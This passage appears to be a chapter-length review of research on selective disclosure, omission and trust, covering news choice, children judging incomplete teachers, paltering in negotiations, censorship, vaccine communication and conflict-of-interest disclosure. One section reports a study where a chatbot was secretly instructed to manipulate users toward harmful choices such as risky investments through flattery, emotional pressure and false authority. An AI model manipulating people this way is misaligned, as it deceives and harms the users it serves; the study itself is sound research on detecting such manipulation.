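Chopra, Haaland and Roth tested selective disclosure directly in a later study, *The Demand for News* (2024). They recruited people who voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020 and first showed them findings from the Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of proposed laws. The agency had estimated that a Democratic bill for a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. *The Boston Herald* had published one article that mentioned only the job losses and another that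 mentioned both figures. Each participant learned about one of these articles, then chose whether to sign up for a newsletter of the newspaper's top stories on economic policy.

A second experiment reversed the slant. Its articles covered a Republican healthcare plan that would reduce the deficit by more than $100 billion but leave over 20 million more people uninsured. The one-sided article mentioned only the increase in uninsured people. The table shows the percentage-point change in sign-ups when participants saw the one-sided article instead of the complete one, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

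| Voters | Omission helped Republicans | Omission helped Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | −8.6 (−11.9 to −5.3) | −2.6 (−6.4 to 1.2) |
| Trump voters | +0.5 (−3.6 to 4.5) | −5.2 (−10.0 to −0.4) |

Participants clearly signed up less often when an omission hurt their side, but omissions that favored their side had no clear effect. Readers who wanted only accuracy would have signed up less often in both cases, and readers who wanted only agreement would have signed up more often when the omission suited them. Using a simple model of the choice, Chopra and colleagues estimated that accuracy and agreement mattered about equally.

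However, both groups of voters thought the newsletter would be less accurate after a one-sided article, whichever side it favoured. When the omission helped Democrats, Biden voters' ratings of accuracy fell by 0.54 standard deviations and Trump voters' by 0.72, but Biden voters kept signing up at nearly the same rate. In this experiment, agreement affected what people wanted to read much more than what they considered accurate. The researchers had shown participants the missing figure, though, which ordinary readers rarely see.

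### Readers who call everything slanted

Some people say they suspect all news, including the kind they agree with. In a 2023 survey by Gallup and the Knight Foundation, 55 per cent of Americans saw a great deal of political bias in news coverage (Fortune, 2023). *People Trust Themselves More Than They Trust the News. They Shouldn't* (Nelson, Sanderson and Lewis) describes interviews that Nelson and Lewis held with a varied group of American adults. One interviewee said of the news, "It's all slanted." Another was "always skeptical".

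These people still followed the news, but they treated it as a first step and then did their "own research", usually through a search engine. One man checked claims on Google while he was still watching the news on television. In the terms used earlier, they relied on the news without trusting it, and trusted their own ability to judge it. They resemble the reader in Gentzkow and colleagues' model, who measures every source against her own impressions and never doubts that those impressions are neutral.

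That confidence in searching may be misplaced. Nelson and colleagues also describe five experiments, from a paper Sanderson co-wrote, in which people judged whether recent news articles were true. Those who searched online to evaluate false stories became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites, which happened more often when they pasted in the article's own headline or web address. Such a search tends to find other pages repeating the story, which the reader may take as confirmation.

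The interviews are somewhat at odds with the idea that people suspect only their opponents. But someone who calls all news slanted may still check unwelcome stories more carefully than welcome ones, and interviews are a poor way to detect that.

### Whether accuracy still counts with opponents

Partisans do read opposing sources, so the strongest version of the view, in which people shut them out altogether, is wrong. Gallup/Knight Foundation (2021) tracked what people read on an experimental news site. Even when the site showed where each story came from, partisans who opened 100 articles chose on average 36 from sympathetic sources, 33 from neutral ones and 31 from opposing ones. Opening an article doesn't mean trusting it, and a partisan may read the other side to find fault. But most of these readers did open opposing sources, which people must do before they can learn that those sources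 are accurate.

They may also learn from it, as participants did in the study of partisan sources described earlier. That finding and the finding that Democrats wanted fact-checked stories from the other side are the best evidence that accuracy affects trust across party lines. In both cases, people had a clear signal of accuracy, either a record they could see or a fact-checker's judgment.

*Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2017 study by Gunther and colleagues of how trust responds to changes in an outlet's content. Changes for the better barely raised trust in a hostile outlet, while changes for the worse deepened distrust. With a friendly outlet, the pattern reversed. This suggests that an accurate source that readers see as hostile would gain little trust from each good report and lose a lot from each bad one. However, "better" seems to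 have meant friendlier to the reader's side, so the result may be weak evidence about accuracy itself.

### Motivated distrust or reasonable inference

People who trust their own side more may be right to do so. In Thaler's first experiment, receivers thought political messages from their own party were 6.0 percentage points more likely to be true. Senders were in fact more honest with their own party, by 5.0 points, so the extra trust that looks like party loyalty was close to the right amount.

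One way to test for prejudice against a source is to hide its name. News Co/Lab's *How media brands affect people's trust in news* (2018) describes an experiment in which people saw articles from outlets including *The New York Times* and Fox News, some with the outlet's name and some without. People trusted the articles less when they knew the source. This shows that reputation matters, but the effect isn't necessarily prejudice, because a reputation can be good evidence. A reader who has often caught an outlet leaving things out should trust its next article less.

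Thaler used a cleverer method in a second experiment. Suppose a Republican guesses that the violent felony rate among undocumented immigrants is 240 per 100,000, and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. A computer then shows her a message that the figure is higher, without revealing whether the message is true. From her point of view, a true message and a false one were each 50 per cent likely to say "higher". She therefore learns nothing about whether the message is true, and should put the chance that it is at 50 per cent. If she gives a higher chance because the message suits her party, her beliefs about crime can't explain it, since her guess already took them into account.

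Receivers rated messages that suited their party as more likely to be true, so some of their trust was motivated. The reader in Gentzkow and colleagues' model would rate both kinds of message as equally likely to be true, because her guess would already reflect her lean. Their mechanism therefore can't fully explain the result. Some doubt remains, because participants who gave a more moderate guess than they really believed would also favour agreeable messages, even if they had no wish to be flattered.

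The same method could test suspicion of selection. Participants would guess two unrelated figures, each equally likely to turn out better for Democrats or for Republicans than they had guessed. A source that knows both figures would truthfully reveal one. Participants would know that the source is equally likely to choose at random or to favour Democrats whenever it can. If it reveals a figure that is good for Democrats, the chance that it was favouring them is 60 per cent, because a source that favours Democrats would reveal such a figure three times in four and a random one half the time. If the suspected source favours Republicans instead and the figure is good for them, the chance is also 60 per cent. If a Republican answers 60 per cent when the suspected source favours Republicans and 75 per cent when it favours Democrats, the extra 15 points are distrust that the evidence can't justify.

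## What happens to trust when hidden selection is discovered

People sometimes discover that a source has been leaving out facts. A buyer's car won't start because of a fault the seller didn't mention, or a second newspaper prints a figure that the first omitted. Trust in the source may then fall a little or a lot. People may also stop believing the true things it says, or think less of other sources that had no part in the omission.

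In the product example, a reader who discovers that the source selected its results rather than picking them at random should lower her confidence in the product from 70 to 60 per cent. She should stop assuming that the source tells her everything, but she still has no reason to doubt that the test took place. But real sources can also lie, and she may reasonably think that someone who hides facts is more likely to invent them.

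### Teachers who leave things out

*Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014) studied how children respond to an omission they know about. Six- and seven-year-olds first played with a toy until they had found everything it did. Some had a toy with four functions (a wind-up mechanism, lights, a spinning globe and music), while others had a nearly identical toy with only the wind-up mechanism. All the children then watched one puppet teach another about the toy by demonstrating only the wind-up mechanism.

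Both groups saw the same demonstration, but the children who knew about the other three functions rated the teacher about 1.1 standard deviations less helpful, which is a large difference for a psychology experiment.

In a second experiment, the teacher then introduced a new toy with four functions and again demonstrated only one. Six-year-olds who had seen him leave something out before explored the new toy more broadly than those who had seen him give a complete lesson. An earlier study, described in MIT News' *The whole truth*, helps explain why. Children whose teacher showed them one function of a four-function toy spent most of their time on that function, while children who had no lesson discovered more of the others. When a trusted teacher shows only one function, children have reason to think there are no others. Children who had seen the teacher leave something out no longer trusted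 him to show them everything, so they kept looking.

This is close to the ideal response. The children could suspect that the toy had other functions without doubting the one they were shown. But they could check by pressing buttons, which newspaper readers can't do. The teacher also had no apparent motive for leaving things out, so his lesson was incomplete but wasn't selective disclosure. And the children knew about the toy before the lesson, so they watched someone else being misled. People who have been fooled themselves may be less forgiving.

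### Something to compare it with

Younger children often do not mark a teacher down for the same omission. In *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018), children rated two teachers from 0 to 20. Each teacher demonstrated one function of a toy, but one teacher's toy had only that function and the other's had four. The table shows the average ratings.

| Age and order | Complete teacher | Incomplete teacher |
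|---|---|---|
| 6–7, complete teacher first | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| 6–7, incomplete teacher first | 15.9 | 8.6 |
| 4–5, complete teacher first | 17.0 | 10.9 |
| 4–5, incomplete teacher first | 15.9 | 15.4 |

The older children rated the incomplete teacher lower regardless of which teacher they saw first. The younger children did so only if they had seen the complete teacher first, even though they had watched an adult discover all four functions and could say how many there were. Gweon and Asaba think young children struggle to imagine a better lesson without having seen one.

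In another experiment, 18 children first saw a teacher name familiar objects correctly, but they still didn't rate the incomplete teacher lower. When 32 four-year-olds saw both toy teachers before choosing the better one, 72 per cent chose the complete teacher.

The younger children had much less trouble penalizing falsehood. A separate group of 12 gave an average of 9.6 to a teacher who called a ball a cup and a stuffed tiger a cow, even though she was the first teacher they rated. That group was small, and naming a ball is easier to judge than explaining an unfamiliar toy. Still, the contrast suggests that children learn to penalize false statements before they learn to penalize omissions, which they can recognize only by considering what else the speaker could have said.

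Adults can imagine a fuller account more easily than four-year-olds can, but they still need to know what it should include. They can learn this from a second newspaper that covers the same story more fully, as the four-year-olds did from the teacher who gave complete information.

### Whether the source knew

Listeners normally expect a speaker to give them enough information. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* describes one theory that speakers implicitly promise this just by asking for someone's attention. But a speaker who didn't know a fact hasn't withheld it.

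Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, tested whether adults take this into account. Their 1,024 participants read a cartoon in which a man finds some or all of a gadget's functions and then shows a woman how it works. Two functions were useful (telling the time and reporting the weather) and two were not (beeping and saying hello). Participants rated the man's teaching ability from 1 to 7.

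People gave a teacher who showed two functions a lower rating if he knew all four than if he knew only those two. They also thought worse of him if the functions he held back were the useful ones, but the usefulness of two functions made no difference when he taught everything he knew.

Bass and colleagues explain these ratings with a model of how a teacher chooses what to show. The probability that he chooses a particular set of demonstrations, d, is proportional to

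e^(α × U(d) − C(d))

Here U(d) is how useful the demonstrations are to the learner, C(d) is the effort of giving them, and α is how much the teacher cares about being useful. An observer who knows what the teacher knew can estimate α from what the teacher showed.

Suppose learning about the weather report is worth 3 to the learner, learning about the beep is worth 1, and each demonstration lowers the teacher's utility by 1. α is 1 for a good teacher and 0 for an indifferent one. An observer who starts at even odds should end up with these beliefs.

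| What the teacher knew | What he showed | Belief that he is a good teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Beep | Beep | 0.65 |
| Beep and weather | Beep | 0.23 |
| Beep and weather | Weather | 0.69 |
| Beep and weather | Both | 0.86 |

The first two teachers gave the same lesson, but the second looks far worse because he knew about something more valuable and left it out. The third also left something out, but he looks fairly good because the beep was hardly worth showing.

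The full model closely matched the average ratings across the study's 15 versions of the story. But people didn't always consider the teacher's knowledge without prompting. After they answered questions about what he knew and intended, their ratings of a teacher who had shown the only function he knew rose by about 0.8 points. Someone who has just discovered an omission may similarly blame the source at first and only later wonder whether the source knew the omitted information.

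Newspaper readers seldom know what a reporter knew, but some omissions leave little doubt. A reporter who quotes one figure from an official report and leaves out the figure beside it can't easily claim not to have seen the second.

### Negotiators who discover that they were misled

In the studies of teachers, nobody misled the participants themselves. Rogers and colleagues' experiments on paltering came closer to a real betrayal. They had 80 students each sell a piece of land, face to face, to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for housing but over $60 million for commercial development. The buyer's firm had always built houses, but this time it planned a commercial development.

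Each seller asked a buyer about his plans. Some buyers told the truth, and others lied, saying they would build houses. The rest paltered with statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Each seller then wrote down the lowest price they would accept and rated the buyer from 1 to 7. After opening an envelope that revealed the buyer's real plans, the seller rated him again.

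| | Truth | Palter | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price the seller would accept | $53.6m | $46.5m | $45.2m |
| Trust before the envelope | 4.67 | 5.05 | 4.82 |
| Change in trust after the envelope | +0.56 | −1.85 | −2.24 |
| Rated honesty after the envelope | 5.99 | 2.98 | 2.32 |
| Change in willingness to negotiate again | −0.26 | −2.11 | −2.12 |

Before sellers opened the envelope, they trusted the palterers about as much as they trusted the honest buyers. This experiment measured trust directly, whereas the experiments on selection neglect only implied that hidden selection doesn't reduce trust in a source. Once sellers knew the truth, the palterers lost nearly as much trust as the liars did.

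Rogers and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between paltering and lying here, but lying could still be quite a bit more damaging. With fewer than 30 sellers in each group, the 0.66-point gap in rated honesty has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. In a follow-up, 155 people imagined the same kind of sale and then learned that the buyer had known the land would soon be rezoned for commercial use. Their trust averaged 3.54 for the honest buyer, 2.54 for the palterer and 2.18 for the liar. The liar again did slightly worse than the palterer, but this difference could also be due to chance.

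Even the honest buyer scored low. He truthfully said that he intended to build commercially but didn't mention the rezoning, and participants may have marked him down for that omission. If so, the gap between his score and the palterer's is smaller than the full penalty for being caught misleading someone with true statements.

These experiments don't show what happens to a source that merely omits information. The palterers answered a direct question with a statement chosen to mislead, while most omissions in the news aren't responses to a question. In a further experiment, 255 people imagined selling a car with engine trouble and misleading the buyer by describing how well it drove. They judged themselves less ethical if the buyer had asked about the engine (2.74 out of 7) than if he hadn't (3.41). The sellers were judging themselves, but if the people they misled would make the same distinction,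 people should forgive an unprompted omission more easily than a misleading answer.

No one asked the sellers, either, whether they still believed the buyer's true statement that his firm had only ever built houses. After opening the envelope, a seller could believe the statement and still think the buyer dishonest, and a trust rating doesn't separate those two judgments.

Someone caught paltering, or misleading with true statements, deserves some extra suspicion of lying. Rogers and colleagues offered 550 people the chance to mislead an imaginary car buyer. Of those who could do it by paltering, 71 per cent did, compared with 55 per cent of those who could do it only by lying, even though the second group were told that lying would make the sale more likely. If everyone willing to lie would also have paltered, about 77 per cent of palterers would have lied had that been their only way to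 mislead, compared with 55 per cent of people in general. A buyer who catches a seller paltering therefore has reason to check the seller's other statements, but would be wrong to assume they are false.

### How palterers see themselves

People who palter, or mislead with true statements, rate their own honesty higher than the people they mislead do. In a study of 98 pairs negotiating online, buyers whom the researchers had told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7. The sellers rated the buyers' honesty at 2.8 after learning what the buyers had known.

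Part of that gap has nothing to do with paltering. Buyers told to answer honestly rated themselves 6.1, and their sellers rated them 4.6. This gap of 1.5 points compares with 2.2 points when buyers paltered, and the difference between the two gaps fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway, which may have lowered their ratings. In a separate experiment with an imaginary car sale, people in the palterer's place rated their own behaviour 3.4 out of 7 for ethics, which is below the middle of the scale, and people in the buyer's place rated it 2.5.

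In the paper's draft, which surveyed 65 executives, 80 per cent thought of themselves as honest when they paltered. In the version published in 2017, which surveyed 184, only 32 per cent did, compared with 5 per cent when they lied. People find paltering easier to excuse than lying, but most of these executives knew that it wasn't honest. A source that selects its facts may therefore be less surprised than the draft suggested when people find out and get angry.

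Harvard has since concluded that one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this paper say that she took no part in collecting data for the main experiments and helped only with the survey of executives. The fourth says he doesn't know. Co-author Todd Rogers has posted the survey data online. The experiments on discovered paltering therefore don't appear to depend on her data, though a replication with more participants would still be valuable.

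### Censorship that people can see

People sometimes see governments hiding facts. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied one such case in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China abruptly blocked Instagram. Many users installed software to get around the block. The software also gave them access to everything else China had blocked, and some joined Twitter and Facebook or read political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia.

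Hobbs and Roberts measured downloads, new accounts and page views, but not trust. Users may have lost faith in the authorities, or they may just have wanted to get their photographs back. They resembled the six-year-olds, who explored more widely once they knew that someone had left something out. Their behaviour also suggests that taking away something people already use attracts more attention than never letting them have it, since most of these users had lived with the older blocks for years.

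In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students given only access never used it, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news for a few months, partly through quizzes with cash rewards. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped. They learned about events that censors had hidden, became more pessimistic about China's economy and trusted its government less.

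This study measured trust, but it can't show that discovering the censorship caused the fall. The students already knew that China censored the internet. They gained the missing information, much of which reflected badly on the government. Someone who reads for the first time about an official's corruption has a reason to trust the government less even if she doesn't care that it hid the story. To separate the effect of discovering censorship from the effect of the information itself, researchers would have to reveal omitted facts that didn't make the government look worse.

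The clearest evidence about a news source comes from East Germany. In the summer and autumn of 1989, thousands of people were leaving the country, and state television hid or distorted much of the crisis. Many viewers could also watch West German channels, which covered it at length. *Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula, 2020) combines weekly surveys of how viewers rated state television with records of each day's West German news. Viewers disapproved of the censored coverage when Western reports let them recognize what it hid or distorted.

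East German viewers could see what their own broadcasters left out by switching to West German television, which served the same role as the complete teacher. Approval of a broadcaster's programmes is also a closer measure of trust in a source than downloads or opinions about a government. But a viewer may rate a programme badly because she finds it patronizing and still believe its weather forecast. East German television also mixed omissions with false or distorted claims, so the ratings can't show how viewers would have responded to omission alone.

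### An AI adviser with a hidden aim

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that exposed manipulation while it was happening. In it, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to push them towards a harmful goal, for example by nudging them into risky investments. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could click to see which words were manipulative and what hidden aim they might serve.

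Participants without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, while those with the labels moved only 3.3 points. The labels also changed what people thought of the chatbot and its advice. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations.

| Participants' rating | Effect of the labels |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is ethical | −0.85 |
| It had good intentions | −0.84 |
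| It is reliable | −0.78 |
| It is capable | −0.52 |
| I plan to act on at least some of its advice | −0.52 |
| Its advice is biased | +0.67 |

Ratings of the chatbot's ethics fell more than ratings of its ability, and with this many participants the difference is unlikely to be chance. People seem to have distinguished the chatbot's motives from its ability, much as they distinguished bias from expertise in the aid worker. But they didn't separate the two completely. A manipulative adviser can be highly competent, yet ratings of the chatbot's ability still fell by half a standard deviation, which is considerable. Suspicion of its motives may have lowered people's judgements of its skill, or they may have reasonably doubted the ability of an adviser that gave poor advice.

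The labels identified hidden aims and tactics such as flattery, emotional pressure and false authority, but not facts that the chatbot had left out. Some of these tactics involve falsehood and others can work with only true statements, so the results are a loose guide to how people would treat an accurate but selective assistant. Smith and colleagues also didn't ask whether people still believed the chatbot's true statements. Participants may have discounted all of its advice equally, including the good suggestions.

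At the end, the researchers told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim, but participants who had seen the labels still rated the advice lower. They had been able to read most of the conversation with the manipulation in mind, while the others had to reinterpret it afterwards. This fits the idea that a late discovery doesn't fully undo a first impression. If so, a source would keep more trust when people catch it only long after reading it.

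After this disclosure, participants also rated AI assistants in general less favorably than they had before the conversation. They were less inclined to think that assistants give competent advice or are honest about their aims, and less comfortable acting on such advice without checking it. This happened in both groups, so the labels can't be the main cause. But the belief that assistants have their users' best interests at heart fell further among people who had seen the labels.

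That is the most direct evidence here that exposing one source can damage trust in others, but the experiment had no comparison group that talked to an honest chatbot. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the fall in trust came from being manipulated and how much from answering a long series of questions about trust. It is also unclear how much of the fall was reasonable. Participants had just learned that a chatbot can pursue a hidden aim, which is a good reason to check what other chatbots say. But they had also learned that researchers had instructed this one to manipulate them, so its behaviour was weak evidence about chatbots without such instructions.

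## Whether admitting unfavourable facts earns trust

A source that hides unfavourable facts loses trust if someone else reveals them, as happened to the palterers in Rogers and colleagues' land sale. It can avoid that risk by volunteering the facts. If the car seller mentions the two breakdowns before the buyer asks, she may trust him more, but she may also decide not to buy the car.

The product example shows how much candour should raise or lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the product is good. If she sees one favourable result and knows that the source picked it from three tests because it was favourable, she should put that chance at 0.60. The table compares this with what she should believe if the source shows her all three results and she knows there were no others.

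| Favourable results out of three | Belief if the source shows everything | Belief if it shows only a favourable result | Effect of candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.60 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 (it shows nothing) | 0 |

A source does better if it admits one bad result, but much worse if it has two to admit. Readers can see in both cases that the source has hidden nothing, so their trust in it can rise while their opinion of the product falls.

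### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result. The researchers ran experiments on representative samples of more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Some participants read a vague, reassuring message about a vaccine, while others read a transparent one that gave specific facts, either positive or negative.

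The negative facts made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. The vague message didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, a summary from the researchers' own institution, adds that openness about neutral and positive facts increased support for the vaccine. It also says that vague messages reduced acceptance, whereas the paper says only that they failed to increase it. An early version of the study had no group that read nothing, so it was hard to tell which messages had changed people's minds and in which direction.

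Petersen argues that people who hesitate to get vaccinated because of a known drawback have a reason for hesitating, and that the authorities can still explain why vaccination may be worthwhile. He thinks vague reassurance makes people feel that someone may be misleading them. If he is right, people can be suspicious of a message without knowing which facts it omits.

Selective disclosure differs from vagueness, however, because a selective source can be very specific about the facts that suit it. The closest match in these experiments is the transparent positive message, which increased acceptance. The results are therefore good evidence that health authorities gain trust by admitting drawbacks instead of glossing over them, but weaker evidence that a source would lose trust by giving precise, favourable facts and omitting the rest.

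### Balanced messages and sceptical readers

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, came closer to testing that. They rewrote official texts that had been written to persuade so that they would inform instead. The balanced versions gave both benefits and risks, stated how good the evidence was and what remained uncertain, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

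In April 2021, unvaccinated British adults under 50 read persuasive or balanced texts about COVID-19 vaccines. The persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service website, described the vaccines as safe and effective and listed minor side effects without saying how common they were. The balanced text gave trial results and the frequency of side effects, and said that nobody knew how long immunity would last. Both texts mentioned that serious side effects such as blood clots were extremely rare, so even the persuasive text included the most alarming fact.

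In a second experiment, 1,034 British adults read about plans for a new nuclear power station. The persuasive text came from government policy documents. The table shows average trustworthiness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Persuasive text | Balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine information | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Its producers | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| Nuclear power information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
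| Its producers | 4.35 | 4.63 |

The small differences for vaccines could easily be due to chance, while those for nuclear power probably aren't. In both experiments, the balanced text raised trust most among readers who already had doubts about the subject. In Kerr and colleagues' statistical model of the nuclear experiment, the balanced text raised trust in the information by almost half a standard deviation among people who were moderately more opposed to nuclear power than average, and had no effect on people who were moderately more in favour. Most participants in the vaccine experiment already thought vaccines were safe and effective, which helps explain why the average hardly moved. The 14 per cent who were most enthusiastic about vaccines trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

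Readers of the nuclear texts also rated how balanced their text was and how open it was about uncertainty. Although each person saw only one text, those who read the persuasive version rated it as more one-sided than other readers rated theirs. This qualifies the finding that people overlook omissions. They may not think of the missing facts, but they can often tell from a text's style that someone is trying to persuade them.

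People who read the persuasive text trusted its information less than people who read the balanced one, but supported the new power station more. They seem to have relied on the text's facts in forming their opinions, even though its tone put them off. Kerr and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions of the new station before they read, so the persuasive text may have increased support or the balanced one may have reduced it. With vaccines, the two groups didn't differ in how many people intended to be vaccinated.

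### Candour or agreement

Sceptics may have preferred the balanced texts because they admired a source that admitted facts against its own case. But the balanced texts also said more of what sceptics already believed, and people tend to trust sources that agree with them. Kerr and colleagues tested only texts that favoured vaccines and nuclear power, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. They would also need to test a text that opposes nuclear power but admits the advantages of nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power would trust that text more than a one-sided attack if they were rewarding candour, and less if agreement mattered more.

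A later study by Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, makes it more plausible that agreement plays a role. The researchers predicted that the better evidence fits people's beliefs, the more trust a source loses by admitting that the evidence is uncertain. As the title indicates, the effect did depend on that fit. For example, an opponent of nuclear power may welcome doubts about evidence that it is safe but resent doubts about evidence that it is dangerous.

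This would limit how much trust a newspaper with readers on both sides could gain by admitting unfavourable facts, because each admission may win over some sceptics but annoy some supporters. But the losses of trust in Kerr and colleagues' experiments were small, and the strongest supporters still trusted the balanced vaccine text a great deal.

### Admitting uncertainty before bad news arrives

Candour may be more useful later, when things turn out worse than people hoped. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) had 328 British adults read either a certain or an uncertain government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, followed by conflicting information. Those who read the certain announcement lost more trust in the government than those who read the uncertain one, and their willingness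 to be vaccinated fell by about a third of a standard deviation more.

Stedtnitz and colleagues found a similar benefit in a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020. Giving people a range instead of a single figure for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness didn't make them doubt the numbers or put them off the vaccine. When later results were worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence in the vaccine than those who had seen a single figure.

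Both experiments concern admissions of uncertainty, such as a government saying that a vaccine is 80 to 95 per cent effective. Reporting a side effect is a different kind of admission, because the government knows the fact and might prefer to hide it. Giving a range also protects trust in a source only if the bad news falls within that range.

Emphasising doubt isn't always candid. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its website to say that studies hadn't ruled out a connection between vaccines and autism. The site had previously said that the two are unconnected, as a large body of research shows. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment, published in *Science* in 2026, in which 2,989 American adults read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier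 and trusted the CDC less, whatever their politics. They were also more inclined towards conspiracy theories.

This looks like the opposite of what Petersen and colleagues found, but the two experiments gave people different kinds of unfavourable information about vaccines. Petersen's messages presented drawbacks as facts, while the CDC's revised text suggested far more doubt than the evidence supports. Scientists can hardly ever rule out a connection completely, so saying they haven't can be literally true and still mislead, much like paltering. In the revised text, the CDC also accused health authorities of ignoring studies, which could reduce trust by itself. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), the researchers say their results are no argument against openness and recommend expressing doubt in proportion to the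 evidence.

### Mentioning an objection and answering it

Psychologists studied candour long before the pandemic by comparing one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which include points against the speaker's case. Some two-sided messages answer these points, while others only mention them. The car seller answers the point if he says that the car failed to start twice but a mechanic has since replaced the faulty part. If he mentions only the failures, he leaves the buyer with an unanswered reason not to buy.

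O'Keefe's meta-analysis combined the results of many such experiments. The table shows how each kind of two-sided message compared with a one-sided one.

| Two-sided message | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the objections, not advertising | Higher | Higher |
| Only mentions the objections, not advertising | No clear difference | Lower |
| Answers the objections, advertising | No clear difference (few studies) | No clear difference (few studies) |
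| Only mentions the objections, advertising | Higher | No clear difference |

An earlier meta-analysis also found that messages that answer objections persuade best, followed by one-sided messages and then by messages that only mention objections. A source can therefore avoid choosing between trust and influence by answering an objection, but only if it has a good answer. The seller has no such answer if the car still has the fault, and can only admit it or hide it.

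Advertisers gained credibility simply by mentioning a drawback, but other speakers didn't. People expect advertisements to be one-sided, so they may be more impressed when one admits a weakness. This fits Kelley's idea of augmentation, in which speakers gain credibility by saying something unexpected. Readers who expect a newspaper to report both sides have less reason to find it more credible when it does.

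O'Keefe's results don't entirely agree with the newer experiments. He found that the audience's initial position made little difference to how two-sided messages worked, but in Kerr and colleagues' experiments it made a considerable difference to trust. Petersen and colleagues found that negative facts increased trust, whereas O'Keefe found no gain in credibility for messages outside advertising that mentioned objections without refuting them. But the comparisons differ. Petersen and colleagues compared their negative message with a vague one rather than a well-argued one-sided case, and Kerr and colleagues' balanced texts also corrected misunderstandings and described the quality of the evidence.

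### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Many advisers must disclose that they would profit from a client's decision. The client then knows why the adviser might be selective, but not what the adviser has left out. Labels on AI-assisted articles have the same limit. López-Pérez and colleagues' experiment with red and blue balls suggests that such disclosures may not be enough, since people who knew that some balls were hidden, but not which kind, guessed as though none were.

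Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can even make matters worse. In their experiment, as described in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, one person guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for a more accurate guess. An adviser gave the guesser an estimate. Advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the guess was higher, so they tended to exaggerate.

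Advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about the conflict of interest. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and that they raised their estimates because they expected guessers to discount them. The guessers did not discount the estimates enough to offset the exaggeration.

Some invented figures show how a person can become more suspicious and still end up further from the truth. Suppose the jar holds $18.

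| | Adviser's estimate | Amount the guesser subtracts | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict hidden | $21 | $1 | $20 | $2 |
| Conflict disclosed | $25 | $3 | $22 | $4 |

Disclosure has tripled the guesser's discount and doubled her error. It would help her only if it increased her discount by more than it increased the adviser's exaggeration. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore confirmed that disclosure backfires when people discount too little. They also found that people discount biased advice better when they see it alongside unbiased advice. Young children in Gweon and Asaba's experiments likewise recognised a poor lesson more easily after seeing a complete one.

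However, Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, cite three studies in which disclosing a conflict improved the advice, so disclosure doesn't always corrupt advisers. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers could also name any figure they liked. A source that reports only true facts can't exaggerate in that way, but a writer who feels that a disclosure has cleared his conscience might select his facts more freely.

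### Following advice that one distrusts

Disclosure can also make people trust an adviser less but feel more pressure to follow the advice, as Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 after six experiments. For example, a doctor might recommend a drug trial and tell her patient that she earns a fee for each person who joins. The patient now has a reason to doubt the recommendation, but if he refuses, he may seem to be calling her corrupt or denying her money he knows she wants. Before the disclosure, he could have refused without offending her, because she would have assumed he was nervous or content with his current treatment.

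Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, examined the fear of seeming to accuse the adviser in three experiments with imagined medical situations and one field experiment with real money at stake. Disclosure lowered people's trust in the advice, but it also made them worry that rejecting it would signal distrust. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, calls this the burden of disclosure.

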